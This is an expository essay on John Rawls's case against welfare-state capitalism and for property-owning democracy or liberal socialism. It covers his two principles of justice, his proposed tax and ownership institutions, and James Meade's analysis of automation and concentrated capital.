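# Rawls on Property-Owning Democracy and Welfare-State Capitalism

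## The two principles of justice and the five regimes Rawls compares

John Rawls (1921–2002) was an American political philosopher who taught at Harvard. His main work, *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition 1999), proposes two principles for judging the political and economic institutions of a democratic society. Both supporters and opponents have often read him as justifying the welfare state, as O'Neill notes in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy* (2009). Rawls rejected that reading. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he argued that welfare-state capitalism, a market regime that guarantees a decent minimum but lets a small class own most productive assets, violates his principles even when it works as intended. He thought two other regimes could satisfy them. Property-owning democracy keeps private capital but spreads the ownership of capital and skills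 widely. Under liberal socialism, society owns the means of production and firms compete in markets. Scholars usually call the two books *Theory* and the *Restatement*.

### The two principles

Rawls calls his conception of justice "justice as fairness". On this view, the right principles are those that free and equal citizens would agree to under fair conditions, which he models as a choice made without knowing one's own place in society. These principles apply to the "basic structure", a society's main institutions taken together as one system.

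Rawls gives the revised wording of the two principles in §13 of the *Restatement* (pp. 42–43). The first principle secures the same full set of basic liberties for everyone: freedom of thought and conscience, the vote and the other political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the protections of the rule of law. The second principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. The requirement to benefit the least advantaged is called the difference principle.

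Rawls gives the first principle priority over the second, and within the second, he gives fair opportunity priority over the difference principle. So a government may not deny a group the vote because that group would block policies that promote growth. Nor may it exempt students from conscription because doing so is an efficient way to build up valuable skills (§13.5, p. 47). The priority holds only under reasonably favourable conditions, where a society could run effective democratic institutions if it had the political will. Priority also means that the difference principle never operates alone. Rawls complains of critics who treat it as his whole view of distribution, when the prior principles also have large distributive effects (p. 46 n. 10).

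One of those effects comes from the fair value of the political liberties, which the first principle guarantees. Beyond equal voting rights in law, this guarantee requires that citizens with similar gifts and motivation have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and reaching positions of authority, whatever their economic and social class (p. 46).

Formal equality of opportunity means that no rule bars anyone from a career. Rawls's fair equality of opportunity also requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. He calls this "a difficult and not altogether clear idea", but he concludes from it that society must provide equal opportunities of education regardless of family income and must adjust the long-run trend of markets to prevent property from concentrating in few hands, especially where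 that could lead to political domination (§13.2, pp. 43–44).

The difference principle compares whole schemes of cooperation by the expectations of the least advantaged, the income class with the lowest expectations. A person's expectations are their expected share, over a whole life, of "primary goods", the things citizens need whatever their particular aims. Income and wealth are the primary goods that matter most here. Suppose one scheme gives the better-off and the worse-off groups 10 units each. A second gives them 30 and 18, because higher pay draws people into training and responsible posts and output rises. A third gives them 50 and 15. The difference principle selects the second because the worse-off group gets the most under it. A rule that maximised the sum would select the third, which has a total of 65 against the second's 48.

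Rawls illustrates the same point with a curve (§18, pp. 61–63). It rises while both the better-off and the worse-off gain, peaks, and then falls as the better-off keep gaining and the worse-off lose. Society should stop at the peak, because beyond it one group's gains no longer benefit the other. Rawls therefore calls the difference principle a principle of reciprocity, meaning that society owes everyone who cooperates, including the least advantaged, terms that benefit them as equals. The principle does not require endless growth, so a society that had stopped accumulating capital could satisfy it, provided its remaining inequalities still benefited those with least (§18.3, pp. 63–64).

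A guaranteed minimum is a different kind of rule because it sets a floor and places no condition on the inequalities above it. Rawls requires a social minimum that covers basic needs and counts it among the "constitutional essentials", the matters on which citizens most urgently need to agree. He leaves fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle to legislation because they require more. He concedes that it is much harder to tell whether a society has met the second principle than whether it has secured the constitutional essentials (§13.6, pp. 47–49).

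### What Rawls wrote, and when

Rawls introduces property-owning democracy in chapter V of *Theory*. He says in §42 that he will assume such a regime because readers are likely to know it better than the socialist alternative (p. 242 of the revised edition). The term comes from the economist James Meade. In §43 Rawls describes the regime's institutions. The government keeps markets competitive and employment high, pays for a social minimum, and taxes inheritances and gifts to break up concentrations of wealth. Rawls does not contrast this regime with the welfare state, and a reader could easily confuse the two. The social minimum might take the form of a negative income tax, a graded supplement to low incomes, which sounds like welfare policy. Rawls adds that when the right background institutions are in place, the resulting distribution of income and wealth is "just whatever it is" (p. 249).

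Edmundson, in *John Rawls*, does not think the readers who mistook Rawls for a defender of welfare-state capitalism were careless. Some passages of *Theory* suggest that Rawls regarded the United States of 1971 as nearly just. In a 1988 essay, Richard Krouse and Michael McPherson listed ten scholars who had made this mistake, including Brian Barry, Amy Gutmann and Carole Pateman. They cited only one, Arthur DiQuattro, who had seen that the theory was unfriendly to capitalism. Rawls acknowledges their essay in the *Restatement* for its discussion of the distinction between property-owning democracy and welfare-state capitalism (p. 135 n. 2).

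He made the correction in stages. According to Edmundson, it first appeared in the 1987 preface to the French translation of *Theory*, and the preface to the revised English edition, dated November 1990 but published in 1999, repeats it. In the revised preface Rawls contrasts only two regimes, property-owning democracy and the welfare state (pp. xiv–xv), and does not list all five. He then adds that justice as fairness leaves open the choice between property-owning democracy and a liberal socialist regime (pp. xv–xvi). He also writes more mildly there that a welfare state "may allow" inequalities of wealth that are incompatible with the fair value of the political liberties.

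Rawls presents the five regimes in §41 of the *Restatement*, where he also states flatly that welfare-state capitalism violates the principles. The book grew out of lectures he gave at Harvard in the 1980s. His editor, Erin Kelly, reports in her foreword (pp. xii–xiii) that the manuscript was close to its present form by 1989, so the verdict is considerably older than the published book. She adds that illness kept him from reworking the text as he had planned, and that Parts IV and V are the most unfinished. The comparison of regimes opens Part IV, which by her account reads as addenda to the fuller parts before it. Kelly is also partly responsible for the order of the sections. What is now §42, which contrasts property-owning democracy with the welfare state in detail, originally came after §50, on the family.

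In a footnote to §42, Rawls calls *Theory*'s failure to emphasise this contrast "a serious fault" (p. 139 n. 5). Edmundson points out that Rawls does not mention this fault in the preface to the *Restatement*, where he goes through his main changes.

*Property-owning democracy* (2015), an entry in a volume edited by Mandle and Reidy, argues that Rawls changed his emphasis rather than his mind, and was never an advocate of welfare-state capitalism. *Theory* mostly supports this. In §43 Rawls already assumes a regime in which land and capital are widely held and no small sector controls most productive resources (p. 247). O'Neill (2011), in *Mercados libres (y justos) sin capitalismo*, speculates that political setbacks in the 1980s and 1990s helped sharpen Rawls's hostility, and cites a 1998 letter in which Rawls deplored American consumerism. The setbacks of the 1980s may well have played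 a part, but the letter is weak evidence of this because Rawls wrote it nine years after the manuscript had more or less settled.

### Five regimes and four questions

Rawls compares regimes as whole social systems, political institutions included (§41.2, p. 136). His five are laissez-faire capitalism, welfare-state capitalism, state socialism with a command economy, property-owning democracy and liberal socialism. One can ask four things about any of them:

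- **Right:** are its institutions just?
- **Design:** can anyone design its institutions so that they achieve its declared aims?
- **Compliance:** will citizens, with the interests and ends that life under the regime tends to give them, follow its rules? Corruption belongs here.
- **Competence:** are the tasks it assigns to officeholders too hard for the people likely to hold office?

Much conservative criticism of the welfare state, such as complaints of waste and corruption, concerns design, compliance and competence. Rawls grants that these matters still have to be addressed, but he sets them aside to ask which regime would be just if people could maintain it effectively (§41.2, p. 137). He starts with justice because Part IV aims to trace what the two principles would require of institutions. He holds that we cannot endorse a principle, even provisionally, before seeing what it implies,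 and that we may find on reflection that we cannot accept it (§41.1, p. 136). He does not attempt the investigation of social theory needed to show that the policies would work, and he calls his arguments here "rough and intuitive".

Rawls isolates the question of justice by using what he calls an ideal institutional description (§41.3, p. 137), an account of how a regime works when it works well, that is, in line with its public aims and design principles. Even a command economy has an ideal description, because "ideal" here does not mean morally good. Weithman, in a review of the collection *Property-Owning Democracy*, divides such a description into a statement of the regime's aims and a description, possibly very abstract, of the institutions meant to achieve them, such as its forms of ownership, taxation and management. An ideal description leaves out what Rawls calls political sociology,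 the social forces that determine whether a real regime achieves its aims.

Weithman reads four of Rawls's five descriptions as simplifications of familiar systems: the capitalism of the American Gilded Age, present-day welfare states, twentieth-century European and present-day Chinese communism, and European socialism. The fifth regime, property-owning democracy, has no existing example, so on this reading Rawls stipulates its institutions, choosing those he believes would realise his principles.

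To show from a description of a regime's aims that the regime is unjust, Rawls must also assume that a regime will not realise certain political values if it does not aim at them and has no arrangements meant to provide for them. He states this assumption twice in §41.3. The two principles require, for example, the fair value of the political liberties. Some regimes, as described, neither pursue that value nor make arrangements for it, so on this assumption they will fail the principles even at their best.

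Rawls assumes that a regime will not achieve a value it does not aim at, but he does not assume that it will achieve every value it does aim at. A regime may fall short because its basic structure can create interests that make it work quite differently from its description. Rawls's example is a society said to be designed for fair equality of opportunity whose social interests make that goal impossible. So if one grants the assumption, an unfavourable verdict holds however well the regime works, while a favourable one depends on the regime working as described.

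### The verdicts

Rawls finds that each of the first three regimes violates the two principles in at least one way (§41.4, pp. 137–138).

| Regime | Ideal description | Rawls's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire capitalism | Seeks efficiency and growth, limited only by a rather low social minimum | Fails: secures only formal equality; rejects the fair value of the political liberties and fair equality of opportunity |
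| Welfare-state capitalism | Guarantees a decent minimum, perhaps a generous one; permits very large inequalities in productive property | Fails: rejects the fair value of the political liberties; lacks the policies that fair opportunity needs; recognises no principle of reciprocity |
| State socialism with a command economy | One party supervises a general plan set from the centre, with little use of democratic procedures or markets | Fails: violates the equal basic liberties as well as their fair value |
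| Property-owning democracy | Constitutional democracy with competitive markets and widely spread private capital | Can satisfy both principles |
| Liberal socialism | Constitutional democracy with social ownership and firms that compete in free markets | Can satisfy both principles |

Welfare-state capitalism has the longest list of failings, and O'Neill matches them to the principles, showing that it falls short on the first principle and on both parts of the second. Rawls is slightly guarded in approving the two acceptable regimes. He says that they regulate economic inequalities by a principle of mutuality, "if not by the difference principle" (§42.1, p. 138), which leaves room for a regime of either kind to adopt some other rule of reciprocity.

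A socialist regime can pass the same test as one with private capital because markets do not depend on private ownership. In §42 of *Theory* (pp. 239–242), Rawls distinguishes between the use of prices to direct resources to their best uses and their role in determining what people receive as income. A socialist government can set an interest rate to choose among investment projects, and charge firms rent for land, without paying the interest or rent to private owners. Workers still choose their occupations, and firms still respond to prices. In the *Restatement*, Rawls adds that economic power under liberal socialism is dispersed among firms much as political power is shared among parties, for instance where a firm's workforce elects its management (§42.1, p. 138).

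Rawls does not choose between these two regimes. He says he does not need to in order to illustrate what the principles require, since either regime can realise them when its institutions work as described (§42.2, pp. 138–139). The first principle includes a right to personal property but not a right to own productive assets, so it does not rule out socialism. In the revised preface he also denies that there is a natural right to worker-owned and worker-managed firms (p. xvi). Rawls holds that a country choosing between the regimes in practice should look to its historical circumstances and its traditions of political thought and practice, and that justice as fairness can offer only guidelines. He had already written in *Theory* that no general answer was to be expected (§42, p. 242), and his corrections left this view unchanged. In the rest of Part IV he concentrates on property-owning democracy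 (§43.1, p. 140).

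## Why Rawls rejects welfare-state capitalism and what he would put in its place

Rawls makes three charges against welfare-state capitalism, concerning political influence, opportunity and reciprocity (*Restatement*, §41.4, pp. 137–138; §§42.3–42.4, pp. 139–140). The political charge is the most important because it falls under the first principle of justice. Edmundson (2014), in *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, identifies it as Rawls's main reason for rejecting the regime.

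### Wealth and political influence

Rawls thinks the small class that controls the economy under welfare-state capitalism will also control much of political life (§41.4, p. 138). His view draws on an old objection to liberal democracy, which he attributes to radical democrats, socialists and Marx. According to this objection, everyone may vote, join a party and stand for office, but wealthier people usually run politics and pass laws that suit them, so the equal liberties of the rest are "merely formal" (§45.1, p. 148).

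Rawls starts his reply by distinguishing a liberty from its worth. The law defines each basic liberty the same way for everyone. Its worth is its usefulness to a particular person, which depends on that person's income, wealth and other primary goods. In Edmundson's example, freedom of speech is worth more to someone who owns a newspaper than to someone who has no time to read one. For most liberties Rawls accepts unequal worth, since the difference principle already makes the liberties of the least advantaged as useful to them as possible. But he grants that the distinction is only a definition and does not answer the objection (§45.2, p. 149). A citizen without influence can still object that his liberty is worth little to him, even if the liberty itself is intact.

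Rawls's answer is the guarantee of fair value, which requires the political liberties to be roughly equal for everyone in worth as well as in legal form.

Rawls gives this guarantee only to the political liberties. He considers extending it to all the basic liberties but finds no good way to do so (§46.1, p. 151). If the wider guarantee meant equal income and wealth, it would be irrational, because it would prevent society from organising itself efficiently. If it meant a certain level of income for everyone, it would be superfluous, because the difference principle already provides one. If it meant giving people the resources their deepest commitments require, it would be divisive, because believers who felt bound to go on pilgrimages or build cathedrals would get more than believers whose duties cost less. Rawls's reason for singling out the political liberties is also not that politics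 is the highest human activity, since he expects it to have a fairly small place in most people's lives (§43.3, p. 143).

His reason is that political influence is scarce in a way that other freedoms are not. He describes the political process as a public facility with "limited space" (§45.4, p. 150). A legislature can debate only so many bills, an election has few winners, and voters have limited attention, so people with greater means can combine and shut out those with less. Religious freedom is different because one person's prayers do not crowd out another's. The usefulness of the political liberties therefore depends much more on a citizen's relative wealth than the usefulness of religious freedom does.

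This is also why the difference principle cannot protect them. The principle concerns whether an inequality makes the worst-off group better off in absolute terms and, as Edmundson stresses, is insensitive to the size of the gap. Suppose a reform would raise the income of the poorest group from 18 to 19 and that of the richest from 30 to 3,000, and no alternative would give the poorest more. Taken alone, the difference principle would favor the reform. The poorest could then buy slightly more of most things, but the richest would go from having less than twice their income to having nearly 160 times as much to spend on winning political arguments. Rawls says only that the principle is "presumably" not sufficient (p. 150), but the reasoning is sound, and it applies with more force to a guaranteed minimum, which is only a floor.

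In §36 of *Theory* (pp. 197–199), Rawls describes how unequal wealth undermines political equality. Parties that depend on private contributions pay too much attention to their donors. Poorer citizens, unable to exert a fair degree of influence, "withdraw into apathy and resentment". The better-off then use the law to entrench their position, which gives them still more influence. Universal suffrage is not enough to prevent this, because private money shapes which proposals reach the voters. Rawls calls for both public funding of political parties and, wherever private ownership of the means of production is allowed, a wide distribution of property. Defenders of the welfare state reply that public funding might be enough. Rawls has no measurements of how readily wealth turns into influence, and he leaves such questions to political sociology. His charge against welfare-state capitalism rests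 on a plausible mechanism and on his description of the regime as doing nothing to block it.

The guarantee applies between citizens with similar gifts and motivation, which seems to leave a loophole. If poverty had left people uninterested in politics, they would lack the motivation, and a society could satisfy the guarantee while ignoring them. Edmundson closes the loophole by reading the guarantee at two levels. People from different classes must have roughly equal chances of acquiring political skill and motivation, and those who do acquire them must have roughly equal chances of using them effectively. Citizens need not take part in politics, but they must be able to count on roughly equal influence if they choose to.

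### Inherited advantage

Rawls allows that welfare-state capitalism has "some concern" for equality of opportunity (§41.4, p. 138), but in the revised preface (p. xv) he calls its efforts "either insufficient or else ineffective" given the disparities of wealth and the political influence that these allow. A welfare state could remedy insufficient efforts by spending more, for instance on excellent schools in every district, but more spending would not remedy ineffective ones, because large inherited fortunes cancel out whatever the schools do.

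The *Restatement* gives part of the explanation in §16 (pp. 56–57). Native talents are only potential, and whether people develop them depends on encouragement, training and early discipline. People also fit their ambitions to the means and opportunities they can realistically expect. A gifted child in a poor household may have given up on a profession well before any examination could reveal the gift. If the political charge is also right, wealthy families can resist the taxes that would pay for better schools elsewhere, so the charge about opportunity depends partly on the charge about influence.

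Rawls is less sure about fair equality of opportunity. He accepts that the family limits how far any regime can equalise opportunity, and he says in a footnote that he does not know whether the principle should keep its strict priority over the difference principle or whether a weaker version would be better (§50.1, p. 163 n. 44). A welfare state could meet a weaker version more easily, though a regime that let very large fortunes pass from parents to children might well fail that too.

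### Why a decent minimum is not enough

Rawls distinguishes two reasons for guaranteeing people a minimum income. The first, which he associates with the capitalist welfare state, is that all human beings are owed the means to a decent life. The second, which he associates with property-owning democracy, is reciprocity among citizens who cooperate as equals (§38.4, pp. 129–130). He concedes that in practice the two might lead to much the same sum. His objection therefore applies even to a generous welfare state, because it concerns the inequalities above the minimum.

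Rawls thinks it matters why society pays the sum, even if the sum is the same, because of what he calls the strains of commitment. These are the difficulties people have in continuing to affirm their society's principles, given where those principles leave them. The strain can become too great in two ways (§38.3, p. 128). People may grow bitter, see themselves as oppressed and be ready for violent protest, or they may become cynical and withdraw from public life, with no sense that the principles are theirs. A decent minimum should prevent the bitterness, but Rawls doubts that it prevents the withdrawal. Preventing it requires that the least advantaged be able to see themselves as full members of society and understand how other people's greater advantages benefit them.

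The welfare state transfers income at the end of each period to people identified as needing assistance, but it leaves in place the inequalities that helped to produce the need. Rawls worries that a "discouraged and depressed underclass" may develop, many of its members chronically dependent on welfare, who feel left out and take no part in the public political culture (§42.4, p. 140). The passage resembles conservative complaints about dependency, but Rawls blames unjust background conditions, not overly high benefits or the character of recipients. In a property-owning democracy, he says, the least advantaged would still control fewer resources than others, but they would be doing their full share on terms that everyone recognised as mutually advantageous, and nobody would have grounds to treat them as objects of charity or pity (§42.3, p. 139).

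Rawls's prediction of an underclass under welfare-state capitalism is weak. He says that one "may" develop and cites no research on welfare recipients. He says only that "we hope" his preferred regime would have no underclass, and he allows that a small one might persist because of social conditions that nobody knows how to change. The moral argument depends on accepting the difference principle or something close to it. Rawls admits that the case for that principle is less decisive than the case for the basic liberties, and that the principle may have little public support (§40.1, p. 133). A reader who rejects his idea of reciprocity can dismiss this charge but would still have to answer the other two.

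### Spreading capital at the start of each period

Rawls's alternative is to change what people own before they enter the market. Property-owning democracy ensures "the widespread ownership of productive assets and human capital" at the beginning of each period (§42.3, p. 139). Productive assets are such things as land, plant and shares in firms. Human capital covers education, trained skills and an understanding of how institutions work. Commentators call this approach *ex ante* and the welfare state's *ex post*, Latin for "beforehand" and "afterwards". (Rawls uses the same terms himself, but about health care: two people can have equal expectations of treatment beforehand and receive very different amounts afterwards, because one of them falls ill.)

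An invented example shows why the timing matters. Ten citizens each earn 20 a year from work. The economy has capital worth 1,000, which yields 5 per cent, or 50 a year. Citizen A owns 910 of this capital and the other nine own 10 each. A therefore receives 45.5 from capital, for a total income of 65.5, while each of the others receives 0.5, for a total of 20.5. The table compares this starting point with three alternatives.

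| Arrangement | A's income | Income of each other citizen | A's share of the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | 65.5 | 20.5 | 91% |
| Full tax and transfer | 25 | 25 | 91% |
| Equal ownership | 25 | 25 | 10% |
| Wide but unequal ownership | 29.5 | 24.5 | 19% |

Under full tax and transfer, the government takes 40.5 from A and gives 4.5 to each of the others. Incomes are then equal, but A still owns 91 per cent of the capital, so A can still decide which firms expand and which towns lose a factory, and politicians still have reason to keep A content. The government must also repeat the transfer every year, and the other nine depend on it. Equal ownership produces the same incomes and also spreads control. The example unrealistically holds total output fixed, because a tax that removed every difference in income would discourage work and saving, and a change of ownership might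 affect output too.

Full tax and transfer also redistributes far more than a welfare state in Rawls's sense. If the guaranteed minimum were 20, a welfare state would transfer nothing in this economy, since everyone already has more than that.

Rawls asks only that land and capital be "widely though not presumably equally held" (*Theory*, p. 247). The last row of the table fits that description better. A owns 190 and each of the others owns 90, so A is richer than anyone else but cannot dominate the economy alone. Rawls gives no figure for how much concentration is too much. He says the limit is a matter of political judgment guided by theory, good sense and "plain hunch" (p. 246).

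A single grant of capital would not keep wealth widely spread, because some people save more than others, some investments fail, and parents leave different amounts to their children. Even if everyone starts from a just position and every bargain looks fair, Rawls expects the accumulated results to concentrate wealth and undermine the conditions that made the bargains fair (§15.1, p. 53). He compares the rules that prevent this to the draft in professional basketball, where the teams that finished lowest choose first among the new players (§14.3, p. 51). The league evens up the teams each year under a rule everyone knows in advance, rather than waiting for one team to become unbeatable and then awarding extra points to its opponents. Rawls never says how long a "period" is, but he relies mainly on an inheritance tax, which works from one generation to the next.

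Rawls would disperse property and still help people who lose a job or fall ill. He says that this "must be done" (§42.3, p. 139), and in *Theory* he assigns it to a separate branch of government because a competitive market takes no account of need (p. 244). *Property-Owning Democracy and the Demands of Justice* (Williamson and O'Neill 2009) accordingly contrasts the two regimes by the relative weight each gives to "after-the-fact" transfers and to the distribution of property. On this account, both regimes set a floor, and property-owning democracy also limits accumulation at the top.

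### Taxes and other institutions

In §49 of the *Restatement* (pp. 160–162), Rawls sketches the taxes that might keep property dispersed. Following Meade, he would tax inheritances and gifts progressively, at the receiver's end. The rate would depend on how much each recipient gets and what kind of recipient it is, so a museum or university might pay a different rate from an individual. The government need not tax the estate itself or cap the total that a person leaves. Suppose each heir may receive 100 free of tax and pays half of anything above that. An estate of 900 left to one heir incurs a tax of 400, but if it is divided equally among nine heirs, it incurs none. The tax thus gives the owner a reason to spread the fortune, as Rawls intends. In *Theory* (p. 245), he says that these taxes exist to correct the distribution of wealth gradually and continually, not to raise revenue. He also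 says that inheriting unequal wealth is no more inherently unjust than inheriting unequal intelligence, so long as the resulting inequalities benefit the least fortunate and leave liberty and fair opportunity intact.

Rawls would use progressive taxes on income and wealth only to prevent accumulations that threaten background justice, and he thinks a just society might not need a progressive income tax at all. To raise revenue, he suggests a proportional expenditure tax, which applies a single rate to what people consume above an exempt amount. It taxes people on what they take out of the common stock of goods rather than on what they put in, an idea he traces to Hobbes. Because of the exemption, people who spend less pay a smaller share of their spending in tax. With a rate of 25 per cent and an exemption of 10, someone who spends 20 pays 2.5, or 12.5 per cent of the total, while someone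 who spends 60 pays 12.5, or about 21 per cent. By adjusting the exemption and the rate, a government could roughly satisfy the difference principle without considering the least advantaged in every decision (§49.5, pp. 161–162).

Rawls intends these proposals, which do not rely on high income taxes, for a society that is already just, where wealth is widely spread and people have earned their incomes fairly. For existing societies, he says in *Theory* (pp. 246–247), even steeply progressive income taxes may be justified, because one injustice can partly offset another.

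The constitution would guarantee the social minimum but not the difference principle, partly because Rawls thinks courts could not competently judge whether an economy satisfied it. A preamble without legal force might mention the difference principle (§49.5, p. 162).

Other institutions serve the principles more directly:

- **Education:** in *Theory* (p. 243), Rawls would have the government either run public schools or subsidise private ones, so that children with similar gifts and motivation have equal chances. The *Restatement* adds training of various kinds (§51.8, p. 176).
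- **Health care:** everyone receives a basic level of care. The legislature may raise that level until further spending would lower the overall expectations of the least advantaged (§51.6, p. 173). Treatment that returns people to normal working life is the most urgent, because fair opportunity depends on it.
- **Elections:** likely reforms include public funding, limits on campaign contributions and more even access to the media (§45.3, pp. 149–150). Some of these would regulate speech and the press, though not the content of what people say. Rawls accepts this because he regards freedom of speech as no more absolute than the political liberties.
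- **The family:** since property-owning democracy aims at full equality for women, it must either equalise the work of raising children or compensate those who do more of it. Rawls mentions a proposal to entitle a wife who raises the children to half of what her husband earns during the marriage (§50.5, p. 167).

Rawls calls his remarks on institutions "illustrative and highly tentative" (§41.1, p. 136), and his proposals do not guarantee the wide ownership he wants. Section 42 requires institutions to put productive means in the hands of citizens generally. The taxes in §49 make it harder to keep a fortune in one family, but they do not give capital to anyone in particular. Williamson and O'Neill observe that Rawls does not require each person to receive an inheritance. If citizen A in the example left the 910 to a handful of relatives and friends, the tax would have worked as intended,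 and most of the other nine households might still own almost nothing. Public education would give their children human capital, but Rawls does not say how they would acquire other capital.

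## What Rawls took from James Meade

Rawls took the name "property-owning democracy" from James Meade (1907–1995), a British economist who proposed several ways to get capital to households that own none. Meade advised the Labour government after the Second World War and won the Nobel Prize in 1977 for his work on international trade. He set out his ideas about property in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), a short book based on lectures he gave in Stockholm.

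In the revised preface, Rawls says he borrowed the term "as well as some features of the idea" from this book (p. xiv n. 6). In the *Restatement* he credits Meade only with the term (p. 135 n. 1). He doesn't list the features in either note, but a footnote in *Theory* points to one of them, a progressive tax on people who receive inheritances (p. 245 n. 15).

Noel Skelton, a Conservative member of Parliament, coined the phrase "property-owning democracy" in 1923, as Tomé recounts in *O que é democracia de cidadãos-proprietários?* (2025). Skelton hoped that profit-sharing and small farms would give workers a stake in private property and so counter socialism. He also wanted referendums that could overturn acts of Parliament threatening property rights. Anthony Eden revived the phrase at the Conservative conference of 1946, and Margaret Thatcher used it in the 1980s when she sold public housing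 and state industries. Between Eden and Thatcher, Labour politicians who doubted that nationalisation was the only route to equality also adopted it. Meade had sketched much of their programme in a 1948 memorandum for the party.

Amit Ron argues that Rawls inherited from the British conservatives a way of speaking in which a property-owning democracy is a democracy limited to suit the interests of property owners. But Weithman, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says that Meade and Rawls both used the phrase as a term of art and ignored its past. Weithman's reading fits Rawls's text better. Skelton's referendums would have protected owners from Parliament, whereas Rawls wants to disperse property so that large owners cannot dominate politics, and he recognises no basic right to own productive assets.

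### Low wages, concentrated ownership and automation

Meade's problem is that employers use wages to judge how scarce labour is, while most people live on them. For efficiency, the wage should roughly match the marginal product of labour, which is what one more worker would add to output. But what a society has to share out depends on its total output per head, which can be very different. Suppose ten workers using a given stock of machines produce 100 a year, and the tenth adds only 2. Employers will hire all ten only if the wage is no higher than 2. At a wage of 2, the workers receive 20 in total and the owners of the machines receive the other 80.

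Meade had studied an extreme case in Mauritius, a sugar-growing island where a few estate owners held most of the best land and the population was growing by 3 per cent a year (pp. 24–27 of the 1993 reprint). Low wages would have encouraged the estates to weed by hand rather than with imported chemicals, and would have helped new industries to compete abroad. But they would also have given most of the national income to a few "sugar barons". Trade unions had instead pushed up wages in the sugar industry by about 45 per cent between 1956 and 1959. This redistributed some of the island's wealth, but Meade thought it made it harder for the growing population to find work.

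He feared that automation could turn Britain into "a wealthy edition of Mauritius" (p. 38). Automated machines raise output per head, but they may provide too few jobs to absorb both the growth of the labour force and the workers laid off when firms scrap old machines. Those left without jobs would have to find less productive work, and the wage at which everyone could get a job might fall (p. 33). Even if wages held steady, owners could take a growing share of output. In the example above, if better machines doubled output to 200 while the tenth worker still added only 2, total wages would stay at 20 and the owners would receive 180. Meade thought such an outcome possible but not certain. At the extreme, he imagined a world of "multi-multi-multi-millionaires" served by butlers, footmen and kitchen maids.

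A simple formula shows how ownership affects the distribution of income (pp. 34–35):

*i* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *lq*

Here *q* is the share of all personal income that comes from earnings, so 1 − *q* is the share that comes from property. For any group at the top of the income scale, *p* is its share of all property income, *l* is its share of all earnings, and *i* is its share of total income. The table gives Meade's pre-tax estimates for the United Kingdom in 1959.

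| Richest part of the population | *p* | *l* | *i* if *q* is 95% | *i* if *q* is 85% | *i* if *q* is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 6% | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| 5% | 66% | 17% | 19% | 24% | 29% |
| 10% | 73% | 27% | 29% | 34% | 38% |

Meade thought the true value of *q* was about 85 per cent. The figure from tax returns was higher, but the returns left out much property income, such as profits that companies kept instead of paying to shareholders (pp. 69–70). If automation lowered *q* to 75 per cent and nothing else changed, the share of the richest 5 per cent would rise from 24 to 29 per cent.

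That is a modest change compared with the world of butlers and footmen that Meade feared. The other 95 per cent, taken together, would be as well off as before if total income grew by about 7 per cent. Meade's scenario requires *q* to collapse. If *q* fell to 10 per cent, the richest 5 per cent would receive about 61 per cent of all income.

Ownership was already very unequal. In 1960 the wealthiest 5 per cent held 75 per cent of personal wealth, and in 1959 the 5 per cent with the most property income received 92 per cent of all such income (p. 34). The table's figure of 66 per cent is lower because it covers the people with the largest total incomes, some of whom had high salaries and little property.

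### Four responses

Meade considers four ways to deal with the problem (p. 38). In what he calls a trade union state, unions or the law would hold wages above the efficient level, and employers would hire fewer people. If the minimum wage covered only some occupations, workers shut out of them would compete for the remaining jobs and drive down pay there. If it covered every occupation, some people would have no work. Shorter hours could spread the work around, but then people would work less than they wanted to, and others would go without services they would have bought at a lower price (pp. 39–40).

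A welfare state would tax the incomes of the rich to subsidise the poor. Meade thinks this is a better method, because wages could fall to the efficient level without leaving workers in poverty. But he has two objections (p. 41). To make incomes substantially more equal in an automated economy, the government would need very steep income taxes, which would discourage people from working, saving and taking risks. And even if it succeeded, ownership would remain unequal. People with capital can live on it for a time, so they can defy an employer or a public official, while people without capital need an uninterrupted income from one or the other. So even where taxes have brought incomes fairly close together, Meade argues, large owners still have more power and status than everyone else.

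This second objection resembles Rawls's own case against welfare-state capitalism, but it concerns a different kind of power. Meade is concerned with a person's bargaining position and independence, and Rawls mainly with influence over elections and laws. A secure, unconditional income for everyone would partly meet Meade's objection, since it would make it easier to refuse a bad job. It would do much less to meet Rawls's, because the rich would still have far more to spend on politics.

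In a property-owning democracy, every citizen would own a moderate amount of capital, often through investment trusts that pooled many small holdings and spread the risk. If automation shifted income from work to property, everyone would share in the gain. Work would become more of a choice. Employers would have to pay well for unpleasant jobs, and people who preferred painting or acting could live modestly on their income from property (pp. 41–42).

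In a socialist state, the government would own the property and could pay out the profits as an equal "social dividend" without having to run the firms. Meade distinguishes the assets a state manages from what it owns after subtracting its debts. British public bodies managed about £21 billion of the country's £50 billion of land, buildings, equipment and stocks, or 42 per cent. But they owed £28 billion, so the state's net ownership was minus 14 per cent of the total (p. 62). Even with its nationalised industries, Britain had no net public wealth from which to pay a dividend.

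Meade wanted to combine the last two responses (p. 64). Public ownership gives the government an income, which lets it cut taxes or pay larger benefits. Private property gives people security and independence. He admitted he could not say where the best balance lay, but he had "a hunch" that Britain needed more net public ownership and a more equal distribution of private property.

Meade proposed an annual tax on large fortunes to build up public wealth. The government would use the money to pay off the national debt or to buy assets that earned an income. He rejected a single large levy on capital because people would keep saving only if they believed the government would never repeat it. They would believe that only if the levy had been very large, which would make it very hard to carry out.

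He later developed the idea of public ownership further. According to Stuart White in openDemocracy's *Citizen ownership*, Meade's ideal was a public investment fund that held half of the nation's assets and paid the returns to every citizen. The fund would hold shares without managing the companies. Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend from a far smaller public fund. Such a scheme fills part of the gap in Rawls's proposals, because a household that inherited nothing would still receive income from capital.

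### Why ownership becomes unequal

Before he turns to taxes, Meade asks why some properties grow faster than others. He writes the growth rate of a person's property as follows (p. 43):

*k* = *S*(*E* + *VK*)/*K*

*K* is the value of a person's property, *E* is what the person earns from work, *V* is the rate of return on the property, and *S* is the fraction of income the person saves. Total income is *E* + *VK*, so the property grows by *S*(*E* + *VK*) each year. Dividing by *K* gives the proportional growth rate, *k*. If *k* is higher for small properties than for large ones, relative inequality falls.

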